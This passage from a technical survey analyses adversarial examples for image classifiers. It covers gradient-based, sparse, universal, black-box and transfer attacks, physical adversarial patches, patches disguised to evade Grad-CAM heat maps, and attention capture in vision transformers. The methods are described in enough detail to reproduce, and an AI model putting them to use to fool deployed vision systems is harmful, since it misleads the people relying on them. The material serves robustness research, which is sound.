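The two enlargement experiments probably gave different results because training distributed the weights differently. Copying pixels adds no information. If one pixel becomes four copies, each with a quarter of the old weight, the largest shift in the classifier's output under a per-pixel limit stays the same. The support vector machine seems to have learned weights close to this pattern, and the ordinarily trained networks did not. More inputs therefore leave more room for harmful sensitivity, but whether a classifier develops it depends on the training.

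### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed another explanation, based on the fact that images of a given kind vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, the corner pixels of a handwritten digit are almost always black. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction with little variation without making many more mistakes on ordinary images, but an attacker can move an image along that direction.

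Suppose two numbers, $u$ and $v$, describe each image. In one class $u$ is close to 1 and in the other close to −1, while $v$ typically varies by 0.001 and is unrelated to the class. The score $u$ separates the classes well, and $u+100v$ does almost as well because $100v$ is usually around 0.1. But adding $100v$ tilts the boundary so that it passes very close to the images. An attacker can then reach it by moving an image 0.01 along $v$, whereas with the score $u$ the move would have to be about 1.

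Tanay and Griffin calculated a comparable case in which the variance along one direction was a millionth of that along the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the labels of only 0.2% of the images, so accuracy on ordinary images would hardly change.

They then produced the effect in trained classifiers. In the two-class problem with black and white halves, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on its weights, a support vector machine's weight vector barely tilted away from the line joining the two class averages. Without the penalty, the machine fitted even the noise images perfectly, and the tilt reached 97% of a right angle. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations now changed its labels, even though it was still linear. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from about 5% to 92% of a right angle, and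 the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

Another of their tests is more like the submarine case. Before training, they rescaled every pixel according to how much it varied. This greatly magnified pixels near the edge of the picture, which hardly vary, and a few of them came to dominate the weights. The classifier mislabelled only 1.2% of ordinary test digits, but an attacker could change its label by altering pixels that did not touch the digit. The rescaling had clearly caused the classifier to over-weight particular pixels.

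Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that, in deep networks, a non-linear form of tilting results from overfitting, in which a classifier adapts to chance features of its training images. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, so overfitting is unlikely to be the full explanation. Tilting also does not require overfitting. In the experiment with 3s and 7s, a moderate tilt improved accuracy on new digits, so directions with less variation can provide real evidence. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on attacked images removes the tilt.

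Boundary tilting complements the linear formula. The formula gives the shift that a set of weights allows, and tilting explains how a classifier can acquire harmful weights and still do well on ordinary images.

### How far a deep network is linear

The linear explanation of deep networks also assumes that the gradient changes little between the original image and the altered one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked this with an algorithm that divides the straight line between two images into pieces on which a network is exactly linear. They applied it to the lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to versions of them altered by the fast gradient sign method. The lines contained many pieces, and in one set of ordinarily trained networks the pieces were typically 1.36 times as dense as in a random direction. Gradients along the lines differed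 from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption is false.

That is strong evidence against a single linear region, but it does not show that the shift is unpredictable. The shift equals the average slope along the line multiplied by the distance. Two gradients with 268,203 entries can have similar slopes along this line even if they differ greatly in other directions.

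Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide evidence that gradients do predict vulnerability. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, then attacked them in repeated small steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. The average size of a network's gradients almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of the training method. Penalising large gradients during training also protected the networks about as well as training them on attacked images.

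Montanari and Wu (2022) gave a mathematical reply in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proving that a relatively small step along the gradient reverses the sign of a network's output with a probability that approaches one as the number of inputs grows. The proof requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image. But it covers fully connected networks with random weights, as they are before training, so it does not establish what happens in the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

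The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reports that Tabacof and Valle found shallow classifiers more susceptible to adversarial perturbations than deep ones, and presents this as a difficulty for the linear explanation. The finding could equally support that explanation, since shallow classifiers tend to be more linear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary networks, so they were more linear. This finding is harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear". A score that hardly changes around an image is both nearly linear and hard to attack. The harm comes from steep slopes in directions that should not affect the label, and near-linearity makes those slopes easy for an attacker to find and follow.

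These measurements concern small changes to the whole image. A patch in the image domain can change a pixel value by half its range, a hundred times the limit that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used. For changes this large, the gradient at the original photograph soon becomes unreliable. The linear formula shows how a small region can outweigh the rest of a picture, but it cannot predict how far a particular patch will shift the logits of Inception v3.

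## How attackers search for a perturbation

A deep network's input gradient changes as the pixels change, so the stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Some attackers limit the perturbation's size and look for the most damaging one within that limit, while others choose a wrong label and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it.

### From one step to many

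The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. If $L$ is the loss for the correct class $y$, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* applied this rule to the panda. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A single step often causes an error, but seldom the specific one an attacker wants. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried the single-step method on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly, searching for the best ε for each. They could always produce some wrong label, but reached a randomly chosen target class in only 2% of cases. Taking many small steps raised this targeted success rate to 99%.

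Projected gradient descent is the standard version with many steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to its nearest end. The range extends ε to either side of the original value, but never below 0 or above 1.

Take an invented image with only three pixel values, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99, and a classifier with two classes. The budget is 0.03 and the step size 0.02. If $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ are the changes to the three values, let the margin of the wrong class over the right one be

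$$-0.14 + 2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 0.5\,\delta_3 + 2\max(0,\; 2\delta_1+\delta_2-0.015)$$

The last term represents an internal feature that stays at zero until the sum inside it is positive. With two classes, the loss rises whenever this margin rises, so the gradients of the loss and the margin have the same signs.

| Stage | Pixel values | Gradient of the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50, 0.20, 0.99 | 2, −1, 0.5 | −0.140 |
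| After step 1 | 0.52, 0.18, 1.00 | 6, 1, 0.5 | −0.065 |
| After step 2 | 0.53, 0.20, 1.00 | 6, 1, 0.5 | +0.015 |

The first step would raise the third value to 1.01, so the projection sets it to 1. The internal feature is now positive, which reverses the sign of the gradient for the second value. The second step therefore raises that value back to 0.20. It would also raise the first value to 0.54, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The margin is now positive, so the label has changed.

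The fast gradient sign method would have gone straight to 0.53, 0.17 and 1.00, where the margin is −0.015 and the label is still correct. It moves the second value the full distance in a direction that was right only at the start.

A search with many steps can still end at a poor solution, so attackers often start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the search. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the search from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the searches ended at points that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that rare, isolated points with higher loss might exist.

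Extra steps matter most against a network that resists attack. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 56.1% with one step, 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty. Testing with the single-step method alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

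### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of 2013, finding the shortest perturbation that produces a given target label. Their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of the target class. The function $f$ is a margin loss, the lead of the strongest other class over the target. With κ = 0 it falls to zero as soon as the target class draws level, and from then on the search only has to shorten the perturbation. A larger κ keeps the search going until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident error. Karmon and colleagues followed a similar margin for the submarine, but with no term for the size of the change.

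The 2013 attack used the ordinary training loss as $f$. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ on MNIST. For random targets, the average distortion was 3.47 with the margin loss and 4.35 with the training loss. A function that stopped when the confidence in the target class reached 50% succeeded in only 55% of cases.

Their explanation is that the same constant $c$ has to balance the two terms throughout the search. A function of the confidence is almost flat near the original image, so the search moves only if $c$ is huge. The function becomes steep closer to the wrong label, and the same $c$ then leaves the perturbation's length with almost no influence on the search. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example.

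The target logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its altered version, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the weaker form of the linear explanation, which requires a steady slope only along the attacker's path.

To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, the attack expresses each value as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$ and searches over $w$, which can be any number. An outer loop searches for the smallest $c$ that still produces the target label. In the comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per image, with 10,000 steps for each value, so the attack takes far more computation than a few steps of projected gradient descent, but it reached every target they tried on Inception v3.

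### Attacks on a few pixels

Each of these searches can change the whole image. An attacker who may change only a few pixels must also decide which ones. The Jacobian saliency map attack, which Papernot and colleagues proposed, ranks pairs of inputs. For each pair it computes α, the combined effect on the logit of the target class, and β, the combined effect on all the other logits. It considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, and picks the one with the largest −αβ. For example, it picks a pair with α = 2 and β = −2, which scores 4, over a pair with α = 3 and β = −1, which scores 3. The attack changes the chosen pair and repeats the ranking until the label changes or too many pixels have changed.

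An Inception v3 image has about 36 billion such pairs, so Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet. Their own sparse attack instead starts with every pixel free to change and finds a short perturbation. It then freezes the pixel that contributes least, measured by its gradient times its change, and repeats until no perturbation of the remaining pixels works. For random targets on CIFAR-10, this needed 13 changes on average, compared with 58 for the saliency map attack.

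In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used the sparsest possible perturbation. They allowed only one of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image to change, but it could take any colour. Their search method, differential evolution, needs only the classifier's confidences, not its gradients. It starts with several hundred random candidates, each consisting of two pixel coordinates and three colour values. In every round it combines existing candidates into new ones, and a new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gives the wrong label a higher confidence.

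On the original CIFAR-10 test images, changing one pixel was enough to produce any wrong label for 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images on three networks. When the attack had to produce a specified wrong label, its success rate was between 3.6% and 6.0%. The paper's abstract leads with a higher figure, 68.36%, from a modified set of images from the Kaggle competition site. Many of those images were already blurred, clipped or speckled with bad pixels, and the team included images that the networks misclassified before the attack. On the same set, trying pixels and colours at random succeeded for 49.7% of images on one network and 15.6% on another.

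Su and colleagues suggested that the build-up of many small changes may not be needed to explain adversarial examples. But their attack does not contradict the linear formula, because it changes the one pixel a great deal. On the Kaggle images, the average change in each colour was about half the full range. Changing a single pixel with an ordinary weight could be enough if the image was already close to the boundary between two classes. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also points out that a network may be vulnerable to one large change without being vulnerable to many small ones, or the reverse.

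### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can also compute a perturbation once and add it to any photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such a perturbation $v$ by going through a set of images one at a time. If adding $v$ already changes the label of image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the shortest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that takes $x_i+v$ across the boundary, and updates

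$$v \leftarrow \Pi(v+\Delta v_i)$$

where Π again brings the result back within the budget. It makes several passes through the set until $v$ changes enough of the labels.

With 10,000 training photographs and pixel changes limited to 10 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. Most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels, which the attackers had not chosen.

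The same pattern is added whatever the photograph shows, so it carries no information about the object, yet it determines the label in most cases. This is some of the clearest evidence that classifiers over-weight certain directions of change. Repeating the search with the images in a different order gave perturbations nearly at right angles to each other, so there is more than one such direction.

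### Attacks from outside the model

Without access to the gradients, an attacker can query the model or rely on transfer. If the model returns scores, the attacker can try changes and keep those that help, as in the one-pixel attack. The Square Attack, which *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes as query-efficient, also uses scores rather than gradients.

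If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image with a wrong label and repeatedly halve the interval between it and the original to find the boundary where the label changes. HopSkipJump combines this with an estimate of the gradient's direction near the boundary. The search can take many queries, which make an attacker easy to detect, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018). The survey also describes the common alternative of training a local substitute for the model and attacking that.

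*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a success rate of 70.79% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 55.43% and was allowed up to 150,000 queries.

Transfer attacks need no queries at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many of them under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a limit of 16/255. The surrogate, the network used to compute the perturbations, is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the picture into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. The figures are the percentages of altered images that each network misclassified:

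| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 49.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| The same in ten small steps | 99.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Small steps double the success on the surrogate but roughly halve it on Inception v3, probably because the search adapts to details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Momentum counteracts this by adding a share of the earlier gradients to each new one, and variance tuning also uses gradients from nearby images. GRA also modifies the gradient calculation. The percentages include any photographs that a network would have misclassified without an attack, so the lowest ones overstate the attack's effect.

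*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) treats high transfer as a sign of fundamental weaknesses rather than quirks of one model. The table supports that for GRA, but it also shows that low transfer is weak evidence against such weaknesses, because success on Inception v3 ranged from 17.7% to 81.9% depending on the search method, with the same surrogate and budget.

Universal perturbations support the idea that transfer comes from several networks being sensitive to the same directions. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels assigned by each of five other networks. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks had less similar gradients, and that perturbations transferred less well between them.

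Their attack-trained CIFAR-10 network shows how much the similarity matters. It correctly classified 50.0% of images under seven-step perturbations computed on the network itself, and 64.2% under those computed on a second network trained in the same way. Under perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy, it classified 86.0% correctly, compared with 87.3% without any attack. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore be vulnerable to very different perturbations, depending on how they were trained.

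### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Transfer success rates count any wrong label as a success, and many of those labels are close to the correct one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They attacked one network at a time, with projected gradient descent or the Carlini–Wagner attack, and collected 289,244 cases in which the altered image also fooled another network. In 59.6% of these cases, the wrong label was among the three classes that the second network had ranked highest for the unaltered photograph, and in 71.1% it was among the top five.

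The correct class ranks first in each of those lists and cannot be a wrong label, so 59.6% of the errors fell into just two classes and 71.1% into four. Labels drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes would fall into those classes 0.2% and 0.4% of the time. The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 75% of the total, but the breakdown by class consistently uses 71.1%.

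The study counted only perturbations that fooled a network other than the one they were computed on. It counted a photograph once for each combination of attack and network pair that succeeded, so easily confused photographs weigh more. Dogs and their relatives made up 13% of the photographs but 18% of the cases, and 84.6% of their wrong labels were other members of the same group. For boats and ships, 42.1% of the wrong labels were other watercraft, although these account for only 14 of the 999 wrong classes.

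An attack that turns one breed of dog into another demonstrates much less than one that turns a submarine into a bonnet. The Carlini–Wagner attacks on Inception v3 indicate how much more a distant label costs when the attacker has the model. They succeeded every time, with these average perturbations:

| Measure of the perturbation | Any wrong label | Random target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
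| Largest change to a pixel value | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Euclidean length | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Reaching a random target took three times the Euclidean length and more than eight times as many changed pixels as the easiest error. Carlini and Wagner wrote that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any desired label. The averages in the top row are slightly larger than a one-bit change, since 0.006 is about one and a half of the 255 steps and 0.01 is about two and a half. Even so, a change that nobody would see could produce the least likely of a thousand labels.

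Reaching a chosen label is much harder when an attack is transferred to another network. Ozbulak and colleagues describe targeted success in this setting as "abysmally lower" than untargeted success. Counting near misses can also inflate success rates. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), which tests generated images on networks the attacker did not use, counts an attack as successful if the target class is among the five highest-ranked classes. Because a clean image may already meet this criterion, the paper also reports a success rate that excludes such images.

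## Whether the network gives the patch too much weight

A patch can succeed even against a network that weights its inputs evenly, so its success alone doesn't show how a trained network processes it. Two early papers on patches disagree about this. One holds that the patch stands out more than any real object in the picture, while the other found that the classifier's gradients often point elsewhere.

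### The toaster sticker

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out to make a patch that an attacker could print once and place beside any object, without knowing the scene, the lighting or the camera angle. They looked for the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\text{target class}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operation $A$ rotates and rescales the patch as $t$ specifies, then pastes it into photograph $x$ at position $l$. The search draws $x$, $t$ and $l$ at random and maximises the average, written $\mathbb{E}$, so a patch gains little from suiting one background or angle. Taking the logarithm avoids the tiny gradients that hamper a search on confidence itself, because log confidence rises with the target logit at a rate of one minus the confidence, which is almost 1 at the start. Karmon and colleagues made their movable patches in a similar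 way, but did not rotate or rescale them, and also lowered the network's score for the source class.

The team used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They computed some patches on all five and tested them on the same five, and computed others on a single model. For a black-box attack, they computed a patch on four models and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs, with the patch at a random position. The computed patches were far more effective than the toaster picture. Patches kept much of their effect even when the team made them resemble a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign.

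For the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues printed the five-model patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 first classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the printed patch to the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack because VGG16 was one of the five models.

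Comparing the sticker with the control, a picture of a toaster, is a better test of over-weighting than looking at the sticker's effect alone. The picture is good evidence that the scene contains a toaster, or at least a picture of one. If a computed pattern of the same size produces the label "toaster" much more often, that is a fairly direct sign that the network gives the pattern more weight than it deserves as evidence. However, the comparison covers only one target class and one control picture, and a larger or clearer view of a toaster might have produced the label more often.

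### One label for several objects

Brown and colleagues believed the patch exploits the way image classification tasks are set up. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct. A network must therefore learn to detect the most "salient" (noticeable) item, and the patch is much more salient than real objects. They did not test this explanation. It makes one claim about the patch's influence and another about the source of that influence, and either could be true without the other.

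They also wrote that patches cause classifiers to ignore the other items in the scene. The confidences can't establish that, because softmax makes them sum to 1, so raising one class's confidence lowers the others. Suppose the logit for "banana" is 10 and gives a confidence of 97%. If the patch raises the logit for "toaster" to 15 and changes nothing else, the confidence in "banana" falls to 0.7%, even though the network has detected the banana exactly as well as before. Testing whether a patch suppresses the object requires looking at the object's logit.

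### Repairing the label with gradient steps

Karmon and colleagues tested the salience claim by repairing altered images. One of their network-domain patches had led Inception v3 to label a killer whale "baseball" with 86% confidence. They took gradient steps towards "killer whale" over the whole picture, patch included, until the correct label returned. They then summed the absolute changes at each pixel and mapped the totals. If the patch were by far the most salient thing in the picture, one might expect most of the changes to fall inside it.

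Many of the changes fell inside the patch, but many others followed features of the whale's body. In a second repair, the team pushed the picture away from "baseball" instead of towards "killer whale". This took less change overall, and again at least as much of it seemed to fall outside the patch as inside. They got a similar map for an image-domain patch that had caused a uniform to be classified as a "jaguar" (82%).

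More surprisingly, the repair left the patch almost untouched in two other pictures. One was a sports car that Inception v3 had labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, and the other had an image-domain patch that had produced the label "tree frog" (80%). Karmon and colleagues concluded that the network does not usually identify the patch as the main cause of the error, and in some cases hardly identifies it as a cause at all.

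Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, describe the salience claim as "invalidated" in their comparison with LaVAN. But later in the survey, they explain patches by saying attackers train them to generate more salient features than the rest of the image.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The repair maps cannot disprove the claim about influence, because a gradient measures the effect of a further small change, while a region's contribution is how much it has already shifted the score. The two can differ greatly even in a linear classifier. In the worked example with even weights, a 42 × 42 patch shifted the margin by 26. The gradient is the same size at every input, so repairing the image by gradient steps would change every input by the same amount. Only 2% of the changes would fall inside the patch, even though the patch caused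 the whole error.

Non-linear steps can hide a contribution completely. Suppose that the margin of the wrong class over the right one is

$$3 - b - \max(0,\,6-a)$$

where $a$ summarises the pixels under the patch and $b$ the rest of the object. The last term is an internal feature that supports the right class. All the numbers are invented.

| State of the picture | $a$ | $b$ | Margin of the wrong class |
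|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| With the patch | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| After a repair by gradient steps | 20 | just over 3 | just below 0 |
| With the original pixels put back | 0 | 1 | −4 |

The patch drives the sum inside the feature from 6 down to −14, and the feature's output falls to zero. The unit is now saturated, so a small change to $a$ does not affect the output. The gradient there is exactly zero, and the repair changes only $b$. A map of the repair would leave the patch blank, even though the patch caused the entire 6-unit drop that changed the label. Inception v3 has many units that turn negative sums into zero, so the iPod map may have the same cause, but Karmon and colleagues did not check.

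The repair is also a targeted attack, with the correct class as its target. Carlini and Wagner could reach any label they tried on Inception v3 with faint changes spread over the picture, so it is unsurprising that changes to a whale's body can restore the label "killer whale". A useful comparison would be to push an unpatched photograph of something else towards "killer whale" and see where those changes fall.

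The whale result may even support the salience hypothesis. The patch covers about 2% of the picture, so if half of the total change fell inside it, the average pixel there changed about 49 times as much as the average pixel outside. The paper includes pictures of the maps but no totals, and the caption describes the patch only as well represented without being the most salient area.

Replacing the patch with the original pixels directly measures the patch's contribution. The original label returns because nothing else in the picture has changed. For the submarine, the patch therefore accounts for the entire shift of at least 9.2 in the margin.

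A more informative test would replace the patch with plain grey or a picture of a real bonnet and record the logits of both classes. This would show whether the patch mainly adds evidence for "bonnet" or removes evidence for "submarine". The patch's weight also depends on its surroundings. A single-image patch lost its effect when Karmon and colleagues moved it by one pixel.

### A few cells with very large values

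Inception v3 and ResNet-50 average the final features over the cells, then apply the last layer's weights. Both steps are linear, so swapping them doesn't change the result. Applying the weights first gives each cell its own logits, which average to the logits for the whole picture. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) used such local logits in *PatchGuard* to study why patches work before designing a defence.

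They attacked ResNet-50 with an untargeted version of LaVAN. The patch covered 3% of the pixels, and they tried five random positions per picture, with 500 steps of projected gradient descent at each, and kept the best result. For ImageNet they used 5,000 validation photographs. ImageNette is a subset with ten easily distinguished classes. The table shows how often the highest local logit belonged to a wrong class, and how often the whole picture received a wrong label:

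| Test set | Wrong cells, original pictures | Wrong cells, attacked pictures | Wrong labels, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

A patch covering 3% of the pixels changed far more than 3% of the cells. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the receptive fields, which are 483 × 483 pixels in ResNet-50, larger than the 224 × 224 ImageNet pictures. Almost any cell can therefore respond to the patch, though not equally. If two successive layers each combine three neighbouring values, the central input enters the result three times and the outermost inputs only once. With more layers, the centre counts for even more, so a distant patch affects a cell much less than a nearby one.

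On ImageNette, almost every picture received a wrong label, even though an average of 43.6% of the cells still favoured the correct class. The number of affected cells hardly explains this by itself. Xiang and colleagues found that the patches tended to create extremely large local logits for the wrong class. They plotted the values above 20 and concluded that plain averaging lets a few such values determine the label.

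Suppose that "submarine" scores 2 higher than "bonnet" in 60 of Inception v3's 64 cells, and "bonnet" scores 40 higher in the other four. On average, "bonnet" then scores higher by (4 × 40 − 60 × 2)/64, or about 0.6, although "submarine" scores higher in 94% of the cells.

This is a concrete case of over-weighted internal features, because the average has no upper limit on what one cell can contribute. However, the histogram compares the correct and wrong classes only within attacked pictures. To judge how abnormal the values are, we would also want to know how large the correct class's local logits get in unaltered photographs.

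Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, report that patches effective on many images usually produce deep feature vectors with very large norms (Euclidean lengths). When they limited these norms, several convolutional networks resisted white-box patch attacks better on multiple datasets. This suggests that the large norms help to cause the errors. But limiting them can also flatten the gradients that the attacker follows, so part of the improvement may come from a less effective search for patches.

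### Heat maps that miss the patch

Researchers often use heat maps to find the part of a picture responsible for a label. Grad-CAM, a common method, first averages the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each feature $k$ over all cells. It then multiplies this average, $\alpha_k$, by the feature's value $A_k$ in each cell, and adds up the results:

$$\text{heat}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

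Grad-CAM comes closer to measuring a contribution than the repair maps do, because it uses the size of a feature as well as its gradient.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, used patches to test Grad-CAM. They argued that a reliable heat map for the wrong label has to highlight the patch, since the attacker changes nothing outside it. They placed a 64 × 64 patch, 8.2% of the picture, in a top corner of each photograph and gave each photograph a random target class. They made both ordinary patches and disguised ones, for which the search also penalised heat at the patch's position.

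| Network | Patch | Target label reached | Share of the heat inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.26% |
| VGG19 | Disguised | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Disguised | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Disguised | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The ordinary patches fit the salience hypothesis well, since they covered only 8.2% of the image but received most of the heat. The disguised patches received no more heat than they would if it were spread evenly, yet they still usually determined the label. A patch can therefore control the label without standing out on the heat map, so low heat is weak evidence that a patch contributed little.

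The structure of ResNet-34 suggests how this is possible. The network averages its final features over the grid cells and applies one layer of weights, so a Grad-CAM map of those features shows the positive local logits, up to a constant factor. The map therefore accurately shows which cells contain evidence for "soccer ball". But each cell's receptive field extends well beyond its own position, so a patch in the corner can create evidence in cells far away, and the map may not show where the pixels that produced it are.

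Grad-CAM also failed to highlight some ordinary patches. Subramanya and colleagues made patches that fool a VGG19-based network on many images. The network was trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 object classes. The "bus" patch received 0.0% of the heat and the "potted plant" patch 1.1%, although they produced their target labels in 92.6% and 98.7% of cases. The sports car labelled "iPod" may be a similar case.

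The team also ran an occlusion test on this network, sliding a small black box over the picture and recording how far the score fell at each position. This test doesn't rely on gradients. Ordinary patches received 80.44% of the heat, and disguised patches received 31.59%, nearly four times their share of the area. The box measured 11 × 11 pixels, about 3% of the patch, so it never covered the whole patch at once. The team had also trained the disguised patches only against Grad-CAM, and training them against the occlusion test might have hidden them better.

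PASCAL VOC is also relevant to the other half of the salience hypothesis. Its photographs can have several correct labels, so training on it does less to teach a network to pick only one. Ordinary single-image patches still made the least likely class rank first in 94.34% of cases. But the network probably began with weights from ImageNet, and the result doesn't show whether the scores of the real objects fell.

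### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer can give a region too much weight in a more literal sense, because it computes a weight for every tile of the picture, and these weights change with the picture. The network represents each tile by a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns each query's scores into attention weights that add up to one. Each token then receives the average of all the values, weighted by its query's attention weights.

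*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that a patch covering a single tile can attract most of this weight. In the models studied, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, far away. If the patch's key moves towards the cluster of queries, it can become the best match for nearly all of them at once.

Training appears to make it easier for one token to capture the attention. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the combined query and key weights could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. For DeiT-B, a related model, the factor was 175. In a simulation with random inputs, one token had to change less to capture the attention when the weights were larger.

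The same study measured a case in which gradients understate a contribution. If the patch's score is 10 higher than those of 195 other tiles, the patch receives 99.1% of the attention. Raising the score by 1 more increases this only to 99.7%, so the gradient is small even though the patch determines almost the entire average. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part through the values. Ordinary gradient attacks therefore treat the weights as nearly fixed.

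To avoid this, the team added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards high scores before the softmax step. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner, using 250 steps with momentum. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model still classified correctly. The attention term here targets the query of the class token, which collects evidence for the label:

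| Model and picture width | Unaltered | Ordinary patch attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224 pixels | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

In the 384-pixel pictures, the patch covers only 0.17% of the area, yet ViT-B still misclassified almost all of them. The attention term made little difference to DeiT-B at that size, so the patch capturing attention doesn't explain every successful attack. ResNet-50, which has no attention weights, resisted a patch in the corner better than the transformers did, though Lovisotto and colleagues noted that a patch in the centre could affect it more. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) also concluded, in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision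 Transformers*, that attention can strongly influence the label under patch attacks.

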